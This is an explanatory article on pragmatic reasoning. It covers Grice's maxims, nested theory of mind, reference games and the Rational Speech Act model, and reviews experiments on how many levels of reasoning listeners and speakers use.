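# How many levels of reasoning about each other speakers and listeners use, and why people differ

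## What does it mean to reason about what a speaker meant?

Pragmatic inference is how a listener gets from the literal meaning of a speaker's words to what the speaker meant. It matters because speakers routinely leave out information that listeners need, and listeners usually recover it. Recovering it seems to depend partly on reasoning about the other person. The listener considers what else the speaker could have said, and the speaker may already have considered how the listener would interpret the words chosen.

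*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) gives the example of a bakery that sells Black Forest cake, plain apple pie, and apple pie with a cinnamon crumb topping. A customer orders "apple pie". The words fit two of the items, so in principle the baker ought to ask which one, but in practice she hands over the plain pie. Spelled out, her reasoning would go roughly like this. The customer has a particular slice in mind and wants the baker to find it. If it were the crumb-topped one, "apple pie" alone would leave her guessing, and the customer could easily have mentioned the topping. The customer didn't, so the order must be for the plain pie.

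The dictionary meaning of "apple pie" includes none of this. If the bakery has only crumb-topped apple pie, Black Forest cake and cheesecake, a customer who says the same two words gets a slice with the topping.

### The alternatives a speaker passes over

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which he first presented in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He observes that conversation is normally cooperative, and that people expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He calls this expectation the cooperative principle and divides it into more specific maxims: speak truthfully, be relevant, be clear, and give the right amount of information. The last of these, the maxim of Quantity, explains most of the inference in the bakery example. It requires speakers to be as informative as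 the exchange requires and no more informative than that, though Grice doubted whether the second half was needed. He compares it to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, "rather than two or six".

An implicature, also Grice's term, is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the listener infers from the choice of words. In the stock example, a person who says "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if every athlete smoked. In the textbook derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* sets out and then criticises, the listener notices that the speaker could have said "all", which would have been more informative. A speaker who believed that all athletes smoke and said only "some" would be breaking the maxim of Quantity. The listener has no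 sign that the speaker is breaking it, and so concludes that the speaker does not believe that all athletes smoke. If the speaker knows whether they all do, it follows that not all do. The speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction, which is good evidence that "not all" is not part of what "some" means.

The derivation has a gap, though. "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of all athletes smoke" are also stronger claims than "Some athletes smoke", but hardly anyone hears "some" as a denial of either. The inference therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the listener thinks the speaker might have used. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, illustrate the point with injuries. "I hurt my finger" suggests that the thumb is fine, because "thumb" is a short, familiar word that the speaker would have used if the thumb were hurt. "I hurt my toe" could still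 refer to the big toe, since "big toe" does not come to mind as readily.

The assumption of cooperation also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on trial for robbing a bank. The prosecutor asks whether he was at the bank during the robbery, and he answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He can imply that he was not at the bank even if everyone in court rightly presumes that he is not trying to help.

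Grice allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature by intuition rather than by working through these steps one at a time. He required only that an argument could replace the intuition. His account therefore explains what would justify the inference, but leaves open how much of this reasoning people actually do. It also describes an ideal communicator. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* points out that real people differ vastly in how readily they draw such inferences, and that some consistently favour the literal reading.

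### Theory of mind and why the nesting has to stop

To reason about a speaker, a listener needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to others. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a study of chimpanzees. They called the ability a theory because mental states are not directly observable and attributing them helps predict what others will do.

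One attribution can contain another. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates this with a newspaper on a table. If David thinks that the newspaper is there, he is thinking about the world, which is a zero-order thought. If he thinks that Jessica knows it is there, he is using first-order theory of mind. If he thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows, he is using second-order theory of mind. The baker's reasoning begins to nest in the same way when she asks herself how the customer expected her to interpret the order. Grice's procedure for working out an implicature includes a speaker who "knows that I know that he knows".

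This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Clark and Marshall showed in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* that even a simple question can seem to require infinitely many layers of it. In their example, Ann and Bob discuss the early edition of the newspaper, which says that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, meaning *Monkey Business*.

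If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann needs to know that Bob knows about it. Now suppose Bob has seen it too and circled it in red. Ann has found his circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has seen the late edition. He knows which film is showing but will still misunderstand her, because he assumes she is thinking of the old one. Ann therefore needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall then add a blue pencil mark and a mirror, and they give a method for constructing, at every depth, a new misunderstanding that only a further layer of knowledge would prevent.

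Each layer takes a little time to check, so checking infinitely many would take forever. Yet people produce phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a few seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox and describe two kinds of shortcut that would resolve it. A speaker may check only the first few layers, say four, and trust that the rest hold, since the cases in which they fail are rare and convoluted. Or she may rely on copresence, meaning evidence that she and her listener had the thing in front of them together, instead of checking each layer. If she guesses wrong, her listener will look puzzled or ask which movie she means, and she can try again.

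The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, took a similar view of strategic thinking in 1935. In a passage that opens *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025), he wrote that people always calculate how their own behaviour and that of others will affect each other, but that the chain of guessed reactions "breaks off comparatively soon".

### The reference game

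To find out how soon, researchers need a task in which different depths of reasoning can lead to different answers. They usually use a reference game, in which a speaker sends a limited message and a listener picks the object it refers to. In Duff and colleagues' version, the listener sees three coloured shapes and receives a picture that stands for one shape or one colour. Both players know that the only possible messages are "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle", so the speaker has no message for "blue" or "square".

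Suppose the objects are a red square, a red triangle and a green circle, and the message is "red". Literally, the message fits both red objects. But a speaker who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle", whereas "red" is the only message available for the square. A listener who reasons pragmatically therefore favours the red square, which researchers call the target. The red triangle, which also fits the message, is the competitor, and the green circle, which does not, is the distractor. In experiments on speakers, the experimenter marks one of the objects and the participant chooses the message.

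The game appeals to researchers because it gives them more control than ordinary conversation, where they can only guess whether the speaker considered saying "thumb" or "several". The alternatives in the game are on the screen, and both players know it. Researchers can also rearrange the objects so that finding the target takes one more step of reasoning, and can work out in advance what each kind of reasoner would choose.

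These games leave out most of what happens in a conversation. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, describe the one-shot games that people play over the web as "artificial, highly constrained, and minimally interactive". The speaker is typically absent and sometimes fictional. The listener cannot ask "which one?", so a wrong guess cannot be repaired as Ann's can. The games also rule out words that English has, such as "square". Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, concede that the missing words are artificial. They reply that the listener's reasoning is very similar to what theorists assume for ordinary implicatures, and that real languages also have expressions that are harder to reach, for example because they are rare. That is a reasonable defence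 of the logic of the task, and "big toe" fits it well. But it does not show that people reason to the same depth in conversation, and Franke and Degen themselves caution that results from reference games do not necessarily generalise to other areas of language use.

### How to count the levels

A finite chain of reasoning needs a starting point. Franke and Degen start from literal language use, which they call level 0. They define every higher level by the same rule, that a person at level n+1 responds to a partner at level n.

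| Level | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends any true message, at random | Picks any object that fits the message, at random |
| 1 | Chooses the message that works best for a literal listener | Assumes that the speaker sends any true message at random |
| 2 | Chooses the message that works best for a level-1 listener | Assumes an informative level-1 speaker |

A speaker and a listener can both behave as Grice's theory describes and still reason at different levels. His informative speaker is at level 1, since she only has to consider how a literal listener would take her words. A listener who counts on the speaker to be informative in this way is at level 2.

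A baker who is a level-1 listener assumes that her customers pick at random among the descriptions that are true of what they want, without trying to be clear. Two descriptions fit the crumb-topped pie, a short one and a long one, but only the short one fits the plain pie, so the order "apple pie" is still more likely to mean the plain one. A level-2 baker assumes that the customer is trying to be understood and chooses the same slice, so an observer could not tell from this choice which level either baker was using.

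The label "L1" refers to different listeners in different papers. Mayn and colleagues note that it more commonly means the listener who reasons about an informative speaker. In Franke and Degen's numbering, which *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* also follows, that listener is at level 2, and L1 is the simpler listener who assumes the speaker chooses true messages at random. Readers can safely identify the level by checking which speaker the listener assumes. If it is an informative level-1 speaker, the listener is at level 2, whatever label the paper uses.

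### Ability, use and belief about the partner

A listener may give the answer a level-1 reasoner would give even though she can reason more deeply. How deeply she can reason may differ from how deeply she does reason in a particular task, and both may differ from how deeply she thinks her partner reasons. Her belief about her partner can change her answer even if the other two stay the same.

Economists face the same confusion with the term "level-k", which describes a player who thinks k steps ahead in a strategic game. Liu and Ziegler point out that it may refer to a cap on the player's reasoning, or to her belief that her opponents stop earlier, in which case she has no need to think further. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, describe a player who understands five steps. If she expects her opponent to play at level 2, she will play at level 3, and an observer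 will see only level 3. They call the highest level a person can conceive of in a given game her "cognitive bound". In their model, even this bound can rise when more money is at stake, so it is not a fixed trait.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a four-year-old gives the message "red". A listener may see what a careful adult would have meant by it and still hedge between the square and the triangle, because a small child might just have named a colour. Mayn and colleagues represent this as the weight the listener puts on the speaker being informative, with the rest going to a literal speaker. Another listener may hedge because he never thought about the speaker.

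More ordinary causes can also keep people from reasoning as deeply as they are able to. Duff and colleagues propose that people begin a task with a simple way of interpreting messages and switch to a more demanding one only when experience gives them a reason to. If they are right, a listener who does badly in a reference game can still be fully competent at drawing implicatures outside it.

In an influential series of experiments by Keysar and colleagues, adults often failed to take a speaker's beliefs into account, which seemed to show a limit on theory of mind. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* disputes that interpretation. The speakers in those experiments followed a script, and its critical instructions were less informative than a cooperative speaker's would have been. Listeners who expected the speaker to be as helpful as people normally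 are would have made mistakes for that reason alone.

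## How do levels of reasoning lead to different interpretations?

Most researchers use the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model to predict what a person at each level would choose. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*. It represents speakers and listeners as reasoning about each other in probabilities. Each speaker and each listener has an equation, and every equation above level 0 builds on one from the level below.

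### The equations

The literal listener, at level 0, has this one:

$$L_0(o \mid m) \propto T(m,o)\,P(o)$$

Here $o$ is an object and $m$ is a message. $L_0(o \mid m)$ is the probability that the literal listener picks the object after receiving the message. $T(m,o)$ is 1 if the message is true of the object and 0 if it is false. $P(o)$ is the prior, or how likely the object seemed before the message arrived. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every object and dividing each result by the total. The literal listener does not reason about the speaker. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, explain that the model includes this listener to prevent an infinite regress and to bring the ordinary meanings of words into the calculation.

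The literal speaker gives every true message the same probability:

$$S_0(m \mid o) \propto T(m,o)$$

The level-1 speaker considers what the literal listener would do with each message:

$$S_1(m \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid m) - C(m)]\big)$$

$C(m)$ is the cost of the message, such as the effort of saying something long. It would matter in the bakery, where the crumb-topped pie has the longer name. In the shapes game every message takes one click, so the cost drops out and the equation shrinks to

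$$S_1(m \mid o) \propto L_0(o \mid m)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the speaker's choice sharpness, which some papers write as $\lambda$. Suppose one message is twice as likely as another to lead the literal listener to the right object. A speaker with $\alpha = 1$ sends it twice as often, and a speaker with $\alpha = 4$ sends it sixteen times as often. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, she picks among the true messages at random, like the literal speaker. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, she always picks the best one. Economists call this rule a soft-max. Frank and Goodman's original speaker chose words in proportion to how specific they were, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to 1.

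Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, show how the speaker's equation reflects Grice's maxims. The modeled speaker never sends a false message, because the literal listener would then give the object a probability of zero. She prefers messages that fit fewer objects, which is the maxim of Quantity, and messages that take less effort. Real participants occasionally click on a message that is false of the object, so Franke and Degen add a small constant to the equation to allow for these mistakes.

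The two remaining listeners work backwards from a speaker, using Bayes' rule:

$$L_1(o \mid m) \propto S_0(m \mid o)\,P(o)$$

$$L_2(o \mid m) \propto S_1(m \mid o)\,P(o)$$

Both listeners consider, for each object, how often a speaker who meant that object would have sent this message. They differ only in the speaker they imagine. The level-2 listener imagines a speaker who has a literal listener in mind, so the level-1 listener plays no part in the level-2 listener's reasoning. The level-1 listener belongs to a separate chain, which starts from the literal speaker and continues to a level-2 speaker. The equation for that level-2 speaker is the level-1 speaker's with $L_1$ in place of $L_0$. *Colors in Context* (2017) describes both ways of building a listener, one starting from a literal listener and the other from a literal speaker.

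### A trial that level 1 can solve

Suppose the screen shows a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle. As before, the speaker has no message for "square" or "blue". All three objects are equally likely beforehand, so the priors cancel out. The message is "red".

The literal listener finds two red objects and gives each a probability of 1/2.

The level-1 listener imagines a speaker who sends true messages at random. If she means the square, she always sends "red", because no other message she can send is true of it. If she means the triangle, she sends "red" half the time and "triangle" the other half. "Red" is therefore twice as likely if she means the square, so the listener assigns a probability of 2/3 to the square and 1/3 to the triangle.

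The level-2 listener imagines a speaker who wants the literal listener to find the object. If this speaker meant the triangle, "red" would work half the time and "triangle" would always work, so with $\alpha = 1$ she would say "red" only 1/3 of the time. If she meant the square, she would have to say "red". When the level-2 listener hears "red", the probability of the square is therefore $1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4$. With $\alpha = 4$, the speaker would say "red" for the triangle only once in 17 times, and the square's probability would rise to about 0.94.

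These are degrees of belief, and listeners can act on them in different ways. To be right as often as possible, someone who thinks the square has a 2/3 chance of being right should pick it every time. Benz and Stevens (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Approaches to Pragmatics*, point out that RSA listeners instead choose in proportion to their beliefs, so this one would pick the square on two trials out of three. Franke and Degen give their level-1 listener a separate parameter for how strongly she favors the more probable object, which lets her come much closer to picking the square every time. Frank and Goodman had participants bet on the objects, which arguably measures their beliefs more directly.

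### A trial that needs level 2

In the next example, a red circle replaces the red square, so the screen shows a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle. The message is again "red", and the target is the red circle.

The literal listener is again split evenly between the two red objects, and this time the level-1 listener is too. Two messages are true of the red circle ("red" and "circle") and two are true of the red triangle ("red" and "triangle"). A speaker who picks a true message at random would send "red" half the time for either object, so hearing "red" doesn't help the level-1 listener tell which one the speaker meant, and the probability of the red circle stays at 1/2.

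The level-2 listener can do better because she also considers how well the other messages would have worked. A speaker who meant the triangle could have sent "triangle", which fits nothing else on the screen. A speaker who meant the red circle had no such option, because "red" and "circle" each leave the literal listener with two possible objects. With $\alpha = 1$, the level-1 speaker sends "red" 1/2 of the time for the red circle and 1/3 of the time for the triangle. The level-2 listener divides 1/2 by the total of 5/6 and gives the red circle a probability of 3/5.

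The extra step of reasoning gives the listener only a small advantage here. Franke and Degen gave each participant twelve complex trials. A listener with these beliefs would pick the target in about seven of them, against six for someone guessing between the two red objects, so a low $\alpha$ can easily make her level hard to detect. The same reasoning is far more useful when the speaker favors the better message more strongly. With $\alpha = 4$, the speaker sends "red" 1/17 of the time for the triangle and still 1/2 of the time for the red circle, whose two messages are equally good. The red circle's probability rises to 17/19, or about 0.89.

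The same two screens also test speakers. If the experimenter marks the red triangle on the first screen, the literal speaker sends "red" and "triangle" equally often, while the level-1 speaker prefers "triangle". If the experimenter marks the red circle on the second screen, the level-1 speaker has no preference, since a literal listener would choose the red circle half the time after either "red" or "circle".

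A level-2 speaker would prefer "red" for the red circle here. She expects a level-1 listener, who on hearing "circle" would lean towards the blue circle, because the speaker has no other message for it, and give the red circle a probability of only 1/3. On hearing "red", the same listener would give the red circle 1/2. With $\alpha = 1$, the level-2 speaker therefore sends "red" 3/5 of the time. Franke and Degen call her "hyper-pragmatic" because she goes a step beyond the informative speaker Grice described.

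### Always taking the best option

Linguists had already described this kind of back-and-forth reasoning without soft-max choices. In iterated best response, each level always takes the option that works best against the level below, and chooses at random only when several options are equally good. Franke (2011), in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, used it to derive implicatures as rational behaviour. (Michael Franke, who also wrote the study with Degen, is a different person from Michael Frank of Frank and Goodman.)

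On the complex trial, the best-responding speaker at level 1 never sends "red" for the triangle, because "triangle" is a better message, but she sometimes sends "red" for the red circle. A level-2 listener who knows this picks the red circle with certainty, whereas the RSA listener gave it a probability of 3/5 or 0.89. On the simple trial, the level-1 listener's probability of 2/3 likewise becomes certainty.

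Franke and Degen take their levels from this tradition and describe what each idealised type would do. In the table, "target" for a speaker means the favoured message, which is "triangle" on the simple trial above and "red" on the complex one. "Either" means a random choice between the target and the competitor.

| Level | Speaker, simple trial | Speaker, complex trial | Listener, simple trial | Listener, complex trial |
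|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| 1 | Target | Either | Target | Either |
| 2 | Target | Target | Target | Target |

Simple trials separate level 0 from the levels above it, and complex trials separate level 2 from the levels below. A person who reasoned at level 3 or higher would also choose the target on both, so these trials cannot distinguish that person from someone at level 2.

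Iterated best response also stops at a different point from RSA. Benz and Stevens describe a procedure that continues until another step would change nothing. On the complex trial this happens quickly, and from level 2 onwards the players effectively have a code in which "red" means the red circle, "circle" means the blue circle and "triangle" means the triangle. RSA's equations allow any depth of reasoning, but modellers usually stop at the level-2 listener, whether or not the players have settled on a code, because they assume that people's capacity for such reasoning is limited.

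Some difference remains even when $\alpha$ is very high. The RSA speaker becomes a best responder, but the RSA listener still weighs the possibilities. On hearing "circle" in the complex display, she would give the red circle a probability of 1/3, because a speaker who meant it might have picked "circle" over "red" at random. The best-responding listener would rule it out.

Strict best responses also cause problems outside reference games. A speaker who means that some but not all students passed can say exactly that. If the extra words take almost no effort, the longer phrase is always her best option, and she never says just "some". A listener who hears "some" then has no expected use of the word to guide him. In the version that Benz and Stevens describe, he falls back on the literal meaning, and the implicature disappears. Franke avoided this by leaving the longer phrase out of the speaker's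 alternatives. With soft-max choices, the phrase can stay in. The RSA speaker still says "some" part of the time, and because "some but not all" is longer than "all", she is more likely to use "some" in place of the former. A listener who hears "some" can therefore infer that not all the students passed.

Another practical advantage of RSA is that it treats worse choices as less common but still possible. Participants in experiments do not all choose the same object, which a theory that allows only best responses has difficulty explaining. With RSA, researchers can adjust $\alpha$ to fit the predicted frequencies to the observed ones as closely as possible. Benz and Stevens caution that having this adjustable parameter does not in itself make RSA the better model.

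### Where the priors come from

The worked trials gave every object the same prior, but people looking at a real screen may find one object more noticeable than the rest. Frank and Goodman defined the prior as an object's salience in the context, which includes both what catches the eye and what the conversation has made prominent. They knew of no way to calculate salience, so they measured it by telling a separate group of participants that a speaker had referred to one of the objects with a word the participants did not know, and asking them to bet on which object it was.

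Scontras and colleagues note that a strong enough prior can reverse an inference. On the simple trial with $\alpha = 1$, the level-2 listener's weights were 1 for the square and 1/3 for the triangle, so she would switch to the triangle only if it had seemed more than three times as likely as the square beforehand. On the complex trial, the weights were 1/2 for the red circle and 1/3 for the triangle, so she would switch if the triangle had seemed more than 1.5 times as likely as the circle. The literal listener has only the prior to help her choose between two red objects. If she finds the target more noticeable, she will pick it without having reasoned about the speaker.

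Researchers disagree about which listeners should have these priors. In Franke and Degen's model, only the level-2 listener takes salience into account, while *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* also includes a prior in the literal listener's equation. This choice affects the speaker too, who can more safely call the triangle "red" if she expects the listener to notice it anyway. Suppose the triangle in the simple trial is three times as salient as the square. With $\alpha = 1$, a level-2 listener who hears "red" gives the square a probability of 1/2 assuming the speaker ignores salience, and about 0.44 assuming the speaker takes it into account.

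Priors matter for ordinary implicatures as well. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, uses the example "Alex ate some of the cookies", where there were four cookies and Alex was equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. A literal listener who hears "some" assigns a probability of 1/4 to Alex having eaten all four. A speaker with $\alpha = 1$ who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20% of the time. The level-2 listener reasons about this speaker and lowers the probability that Alex ate all four to 1/16. In the textbook derivation, the listener concludes that Alex left at least one cookie, whereas this listener only finds it very likely.

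If everyone knows that Alex nearly always eats all the cookies, hearing "some" makes that outcome less likely in Degen's calculation, though it remains the most likely one. But Degen reports preliminary evidence that priors influence people's inferences from "some" less than the basic model predicts, although they matter a great deal in simple reference games.

### A description of the problem

Goodman and Frank call RSA a "computational-level description", a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a description specifies the problem a person has to solve and what a good solution would be, but not how the mind reaches it. Goodman and Frank therefore did not propose the equations as a list of steps that a listener goes through, and they expect that there are many possible ways to reach the solution. For example, a listener could find the target on both worked trials by picking, from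 the objects that fit the message, the one that no single message identifies on its own. She would give the same answers as an ideal level-2 listener without thinking about what the speaker expected.

Degen adds that exact Bayesian calculations become unmanageable for large problems, so the mind must approximate them somehow. She also notes that most modellers treat the literal listener as a "dummy" component and do not claim that such listeners exist.

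Franke and Degen go further and use the levels to classify actual people. They argue that this represents differences in people's mental resources without committing to any particular mental process. On that reading, a level-1 listener is defined by the trials she can solve, whether or not she imagines a speaker who picks true messages at random. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* questions whether people who solve only the simple trials imagine such a speaker.

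## How many levels do listeners and speakers use?

The experiment that introduced the RSA model seemed to show that ordinary listeners reason at level 2. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and asked each one question about a set of three objects, which differed in two respects such as colour and shape. In the speaker group, 206 people looked at a marked object and bet on which of two words a speaker would use for it. In the listener group, 263 people read a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. The other 276 people bet on the object without understanding the word, and their bets measured each object's salience.

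Frank and Goodman averaged the bets within each of the seven types of arrangement and compared the averages with the predictions of a model in which α was 1. The correlation was 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners, where 1 would mean that bets rose exactly in line with predictions. Salience alone hardly correlated with the listeners' bets (0.19). A natural explanation for the model's close fit was that listeners do reason about an informative speaker.

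### What the correlation of 0.99 rested on

Sikos and colleagues re-examined the original trials and found that most could not test this conclusion. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In another 40%, it fitted several objects that reasoning could not distinguish. Reasoning could help in the remaining quarter or so. In about 17% of all trials, a level-2 listener would favour one object. In about 8%, she would judge one object less likely but still have to guess between two others.

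The easy trials raise the correlation because any model that includes the meaning of "blue" predicts a bet of 100 on the only blue object and 0 on a green one. When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners fell to 0.87. That is still high, but they had no simpler model to compare it with.

In all of the 17% of trials that had a best answer, listeners needed level-2 reasoning to find it. Every object in this game has one word for its colour and one for its shape, so a level-1 listener learns no more from the word than a literal listener does.

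Sikos and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, a literal listener who rules out the objects that the word does not fit and chooses among the rest by salience. The low correlation of 0.19 is not evidence against this listener, because the salience bets covered all three objects, including those the word would have excluded. In Sikos and colleagues' first experiment, salience correlated with listeners' choices at 0.15 overall but at 0.70 on the trials where pragmatic reasoning could make a difference.

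### One choice per person

In that experiment, 3,374 people each made a single choice as a speaker, as a listener or in the salience task. Sikos and colleagues replaced the plain shapes with fish, boots, tables and mitts in muted colours, so that colour would not stand out too much, and they tested 24 combinations of arrangement and word. The RSA model's predictions correlated with the listeners' choices at 0.87. The literal listener model's correlation was slightly but significantly higher, at 0.89. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100 lowered the correlations to 0.52 for the RSA model and 0.61 for the literal listener model.

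The canonical test of pragmatic reasoning works like the complex trial with the red circle, using an arrangement such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Whether the word is "blue" or "boot", the target is the blue boot, the only object without a word to itself. A level-2 listener with α = 1 and no salience preference would again pick it 60% of the time. The listeners in the three experiments did this:

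| Experiment | Target choices after a colour word | Target choices after a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | 45% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |

The second experiment used only arrangements of this kind, with 960 listeners and 480 people in the salience task. Half of the participants saw boots and mitts, and their results are in the table. The other half saw circles and squares, for which the listeners' results were 56% and 45%. The third experiment, with 405 listeners and 406 people in the salience task, used a story meant to make people care more about the answer. A supervillain had planted a bomb in the participant's city, and the speaker was now a bomb-squad officer helping to disarm it. People rated this version as more engaging (88 out of 100, against 81), but the listeners chose the target no more often.

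Listeners therefore showed signs of level-2 reasoning only after colour words, and only in two of the three experiments. Sikos and colleagues suspect the even split after colour words in the first experiment was a fluke. They suggest that colour words help because people normally name a concrete object with a noun, so a bare "blue" is slightly odd and may make the listener wonder why the speaker chose it. The basic RSA model does not distinguish nouns from adjectives, so it cannot explain the difference.

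On the trials where reasoning about the speaker could only make one object less likely, salience outweighed that reasoning. For example, if the screen shows two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word is "blue", a level-2 listener should lean towards the boots, because a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". But 69% of the people in the first experiment's salience task picked the mitt, which was the odd one out, and so did 79% of the listeners. With those salience figures and α = 1, even the RSA model gives the mitt a probability of about 0.58, against 0.69 for the literal listener. The RSA model's predictions correlated with choices on such trials at 0.92, but when Sikos and colleagues took salience out of the model, the correlation became −0.99, because the salience prior had reversed the pattern that reasoning about the speaker predicted.

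Even so, listeners in single-trial games may not always be literal. Sikos and colleagues also reproduce figures from a 2015 replication by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke, in which the target was a green circle shown beside a green square and a blue circle. In the salience task, only 12% of people picked the target, while 30% picked the green square. A literal listener who heard "green" and went by salience would have picked the target 29% of the time. Listeners actually picked it 64% of the time, which neither salience nor guessing explains. After "circle", they picked it 35% of the time, which is below chance but still twice the rate expected from salience.

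### Sixty-six trials per person

If each listener makes only one choice and 60% pick the target, we can't tell whether everyone leans slightly towards it or a few people always find it while the rest guess. Franke and Degen therefore gave each participant 66 trials. Their objects were robots and monsters wearing hats or scarves, and the messages were pictures of a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat and a blue hat. There was no message for "robot" or "scarf", so a robot in a red hat corresponded to the red square in the shapes game. The missing messages made it possible to include simple trials, which the game with a word for every feature could not.

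Each participant had 12 simple trials, 12 complex trials and 42 fillers. Some fillers had an obvious answer and others did not, for example because two identical objects both fitted the message. Many fillers reused the arrangements from the simple and complex trials but made a different object correct, so that participants could not simply learn which kind of object tended to be right. Franke and Degen dropped the 15% of participants who made the most errors, leaving 51 listeners and 50 speakers. The remaining participants chose the target as follows.

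| | Simple | Complex | Ambiguous fillers | Unambiguous fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 77% | 57% | 46% | 99% |
| Speakers | 82% | 53% | 48% | 96% |

Listeners did modestly but reliably better on complex trials than on the ambiguous fillers, so at least some of them were sometimes reasoning at level 2. For speakers, the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. But only a level-2 speaker has a reason to prefer one true message to the other on a complex trial, so a group made up entirely of competent Gricean speakers would score 50%.

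Franke and Degen first fitted the standard RSA model to the averages, treating every speaker as level 1 and every listener as level 2. When the model included salience and some noise in the choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the averages. They then asked whether the same model could account for each individual's choices.

### Sorting people into levels

To find out, they built a mixture model that assumes each participant has one level, 0, 1 or 2, and keeps it throughout the experiment. This seemed reasonable because listeners' choices showed no sign of changing over the trials. For each level, the model gives the probability of choosing the target, the competitor or a distractor on each type of trial. For example, a listener who picks the target on 12 simple trials and 6 complex ones fits level 1 much better than level 0 or level 2.

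The model does not know in advance how common each level is. It begins by treating every possible division of the population as equally likely, and estimates the shares together with each person's level, the choice sharpness and the rate of outright errors. Everyone in the same role has the same sharpness and error rate. The estimated shares, with 95% intervals in brackets, were these:

| Level | Listeners | Speakers |
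|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% (17–44%) | 12% (4–21%) |
| 1 | 56% (41–70%) | 84% (74–94%) |
| 2 | 14% (5–24%) | 4% (0–10%) |

Most individuals fell clearly into one level. Only three listeners were hard to place. Of the 50 speakers, 45 were most likely at level 1, four were most likely literal and one was most likely at level 2.

A model with three levels can always fit at least as well as a model with one, since it can put everyone in the same level. Franke and Degen therefore compared the two with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by its probability under the other, each averaged over all the parameter values that the model allowed beforehand. A flexible model spreads its predictions over many possible results, so the Bayes factor favors it only if the observed results were improbable under the simpler model.

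For technical reasons, they could not test the claim that everyone is Gricean, so they tested the claim that 95% are. For listeners, where Gricean means level 2, the Bayes factor was $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$, or odds of about 36 billion to one in favour of the mixture. For speakers, where Gricean means level 1, it was 3.955, which slightly favours the simpler model, but only if the model allows for some exceptions. Most speakers are Gricean, but not nearly all, since raising the share of level-1 speakers from 95% to 99% lowered the factor to 0.004, or 250 to one against the simpler model.

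These trials cannot detect anyone above level 2. In their 2016 review, Goodman and Frank called the evidence for deeper reasoning in language comprehension mixed. In several experiments that required more reasoning steps than the standard RSA listener takes, participants performed at about chance. In a more complex task, roughly 15% of people showed signs of deeper reasoning.

### Why averages mislead

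One model can match the averages closely and still fit individuals badly. If everyone were a level-2 listener with α = 1 and no salience preference, choosing in proportion to their beliefs, they would pick the target on 75% of simple trials and 60% of complex ones. Franke and Degen's listeners averaged 77% and 57%, so the theory looks nearly right when judged by averages alone.

A mixed population could produce the same averages as the noisy level-2 listener, even if nobody in it behaved like that listener. Suppose half the people are at level 0, 30% are at level 1 and 20% are at level 2, and each behaves exactly like the idealised type, guessing only when the target and the competitor seem equally good. On simple trials, half of them guess and the other half are always right, so average accuracy is 75%. On complex trials, 80% guess and 20% are always right, so average accuracy is 60%.

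The two populations differ in how many people do very well. A listener with a 60% chance of getting each complex trial right has only about a 2% chance of getting 11 or more of the 12 right, so probably one of 51 such listeners would score that high. In the mixed population, about 20% would, or ten of the 51.

Real listeners' scores varied more than chance would explain. If every listener had a 75% chance of answering a simple trial correctly and a 60% chance on a complex one, their scores over 12 trials of each type would have standard deviations (a measure of spread) of about 0.13 and 0.14. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg recalculated the figures for Franke and Degen's listeners and found 0.19 and 0.18. Listeners who did well on complex trials also tended to do well on simple ones, as we would expect if people differ in how many levels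 of reasoning they use.

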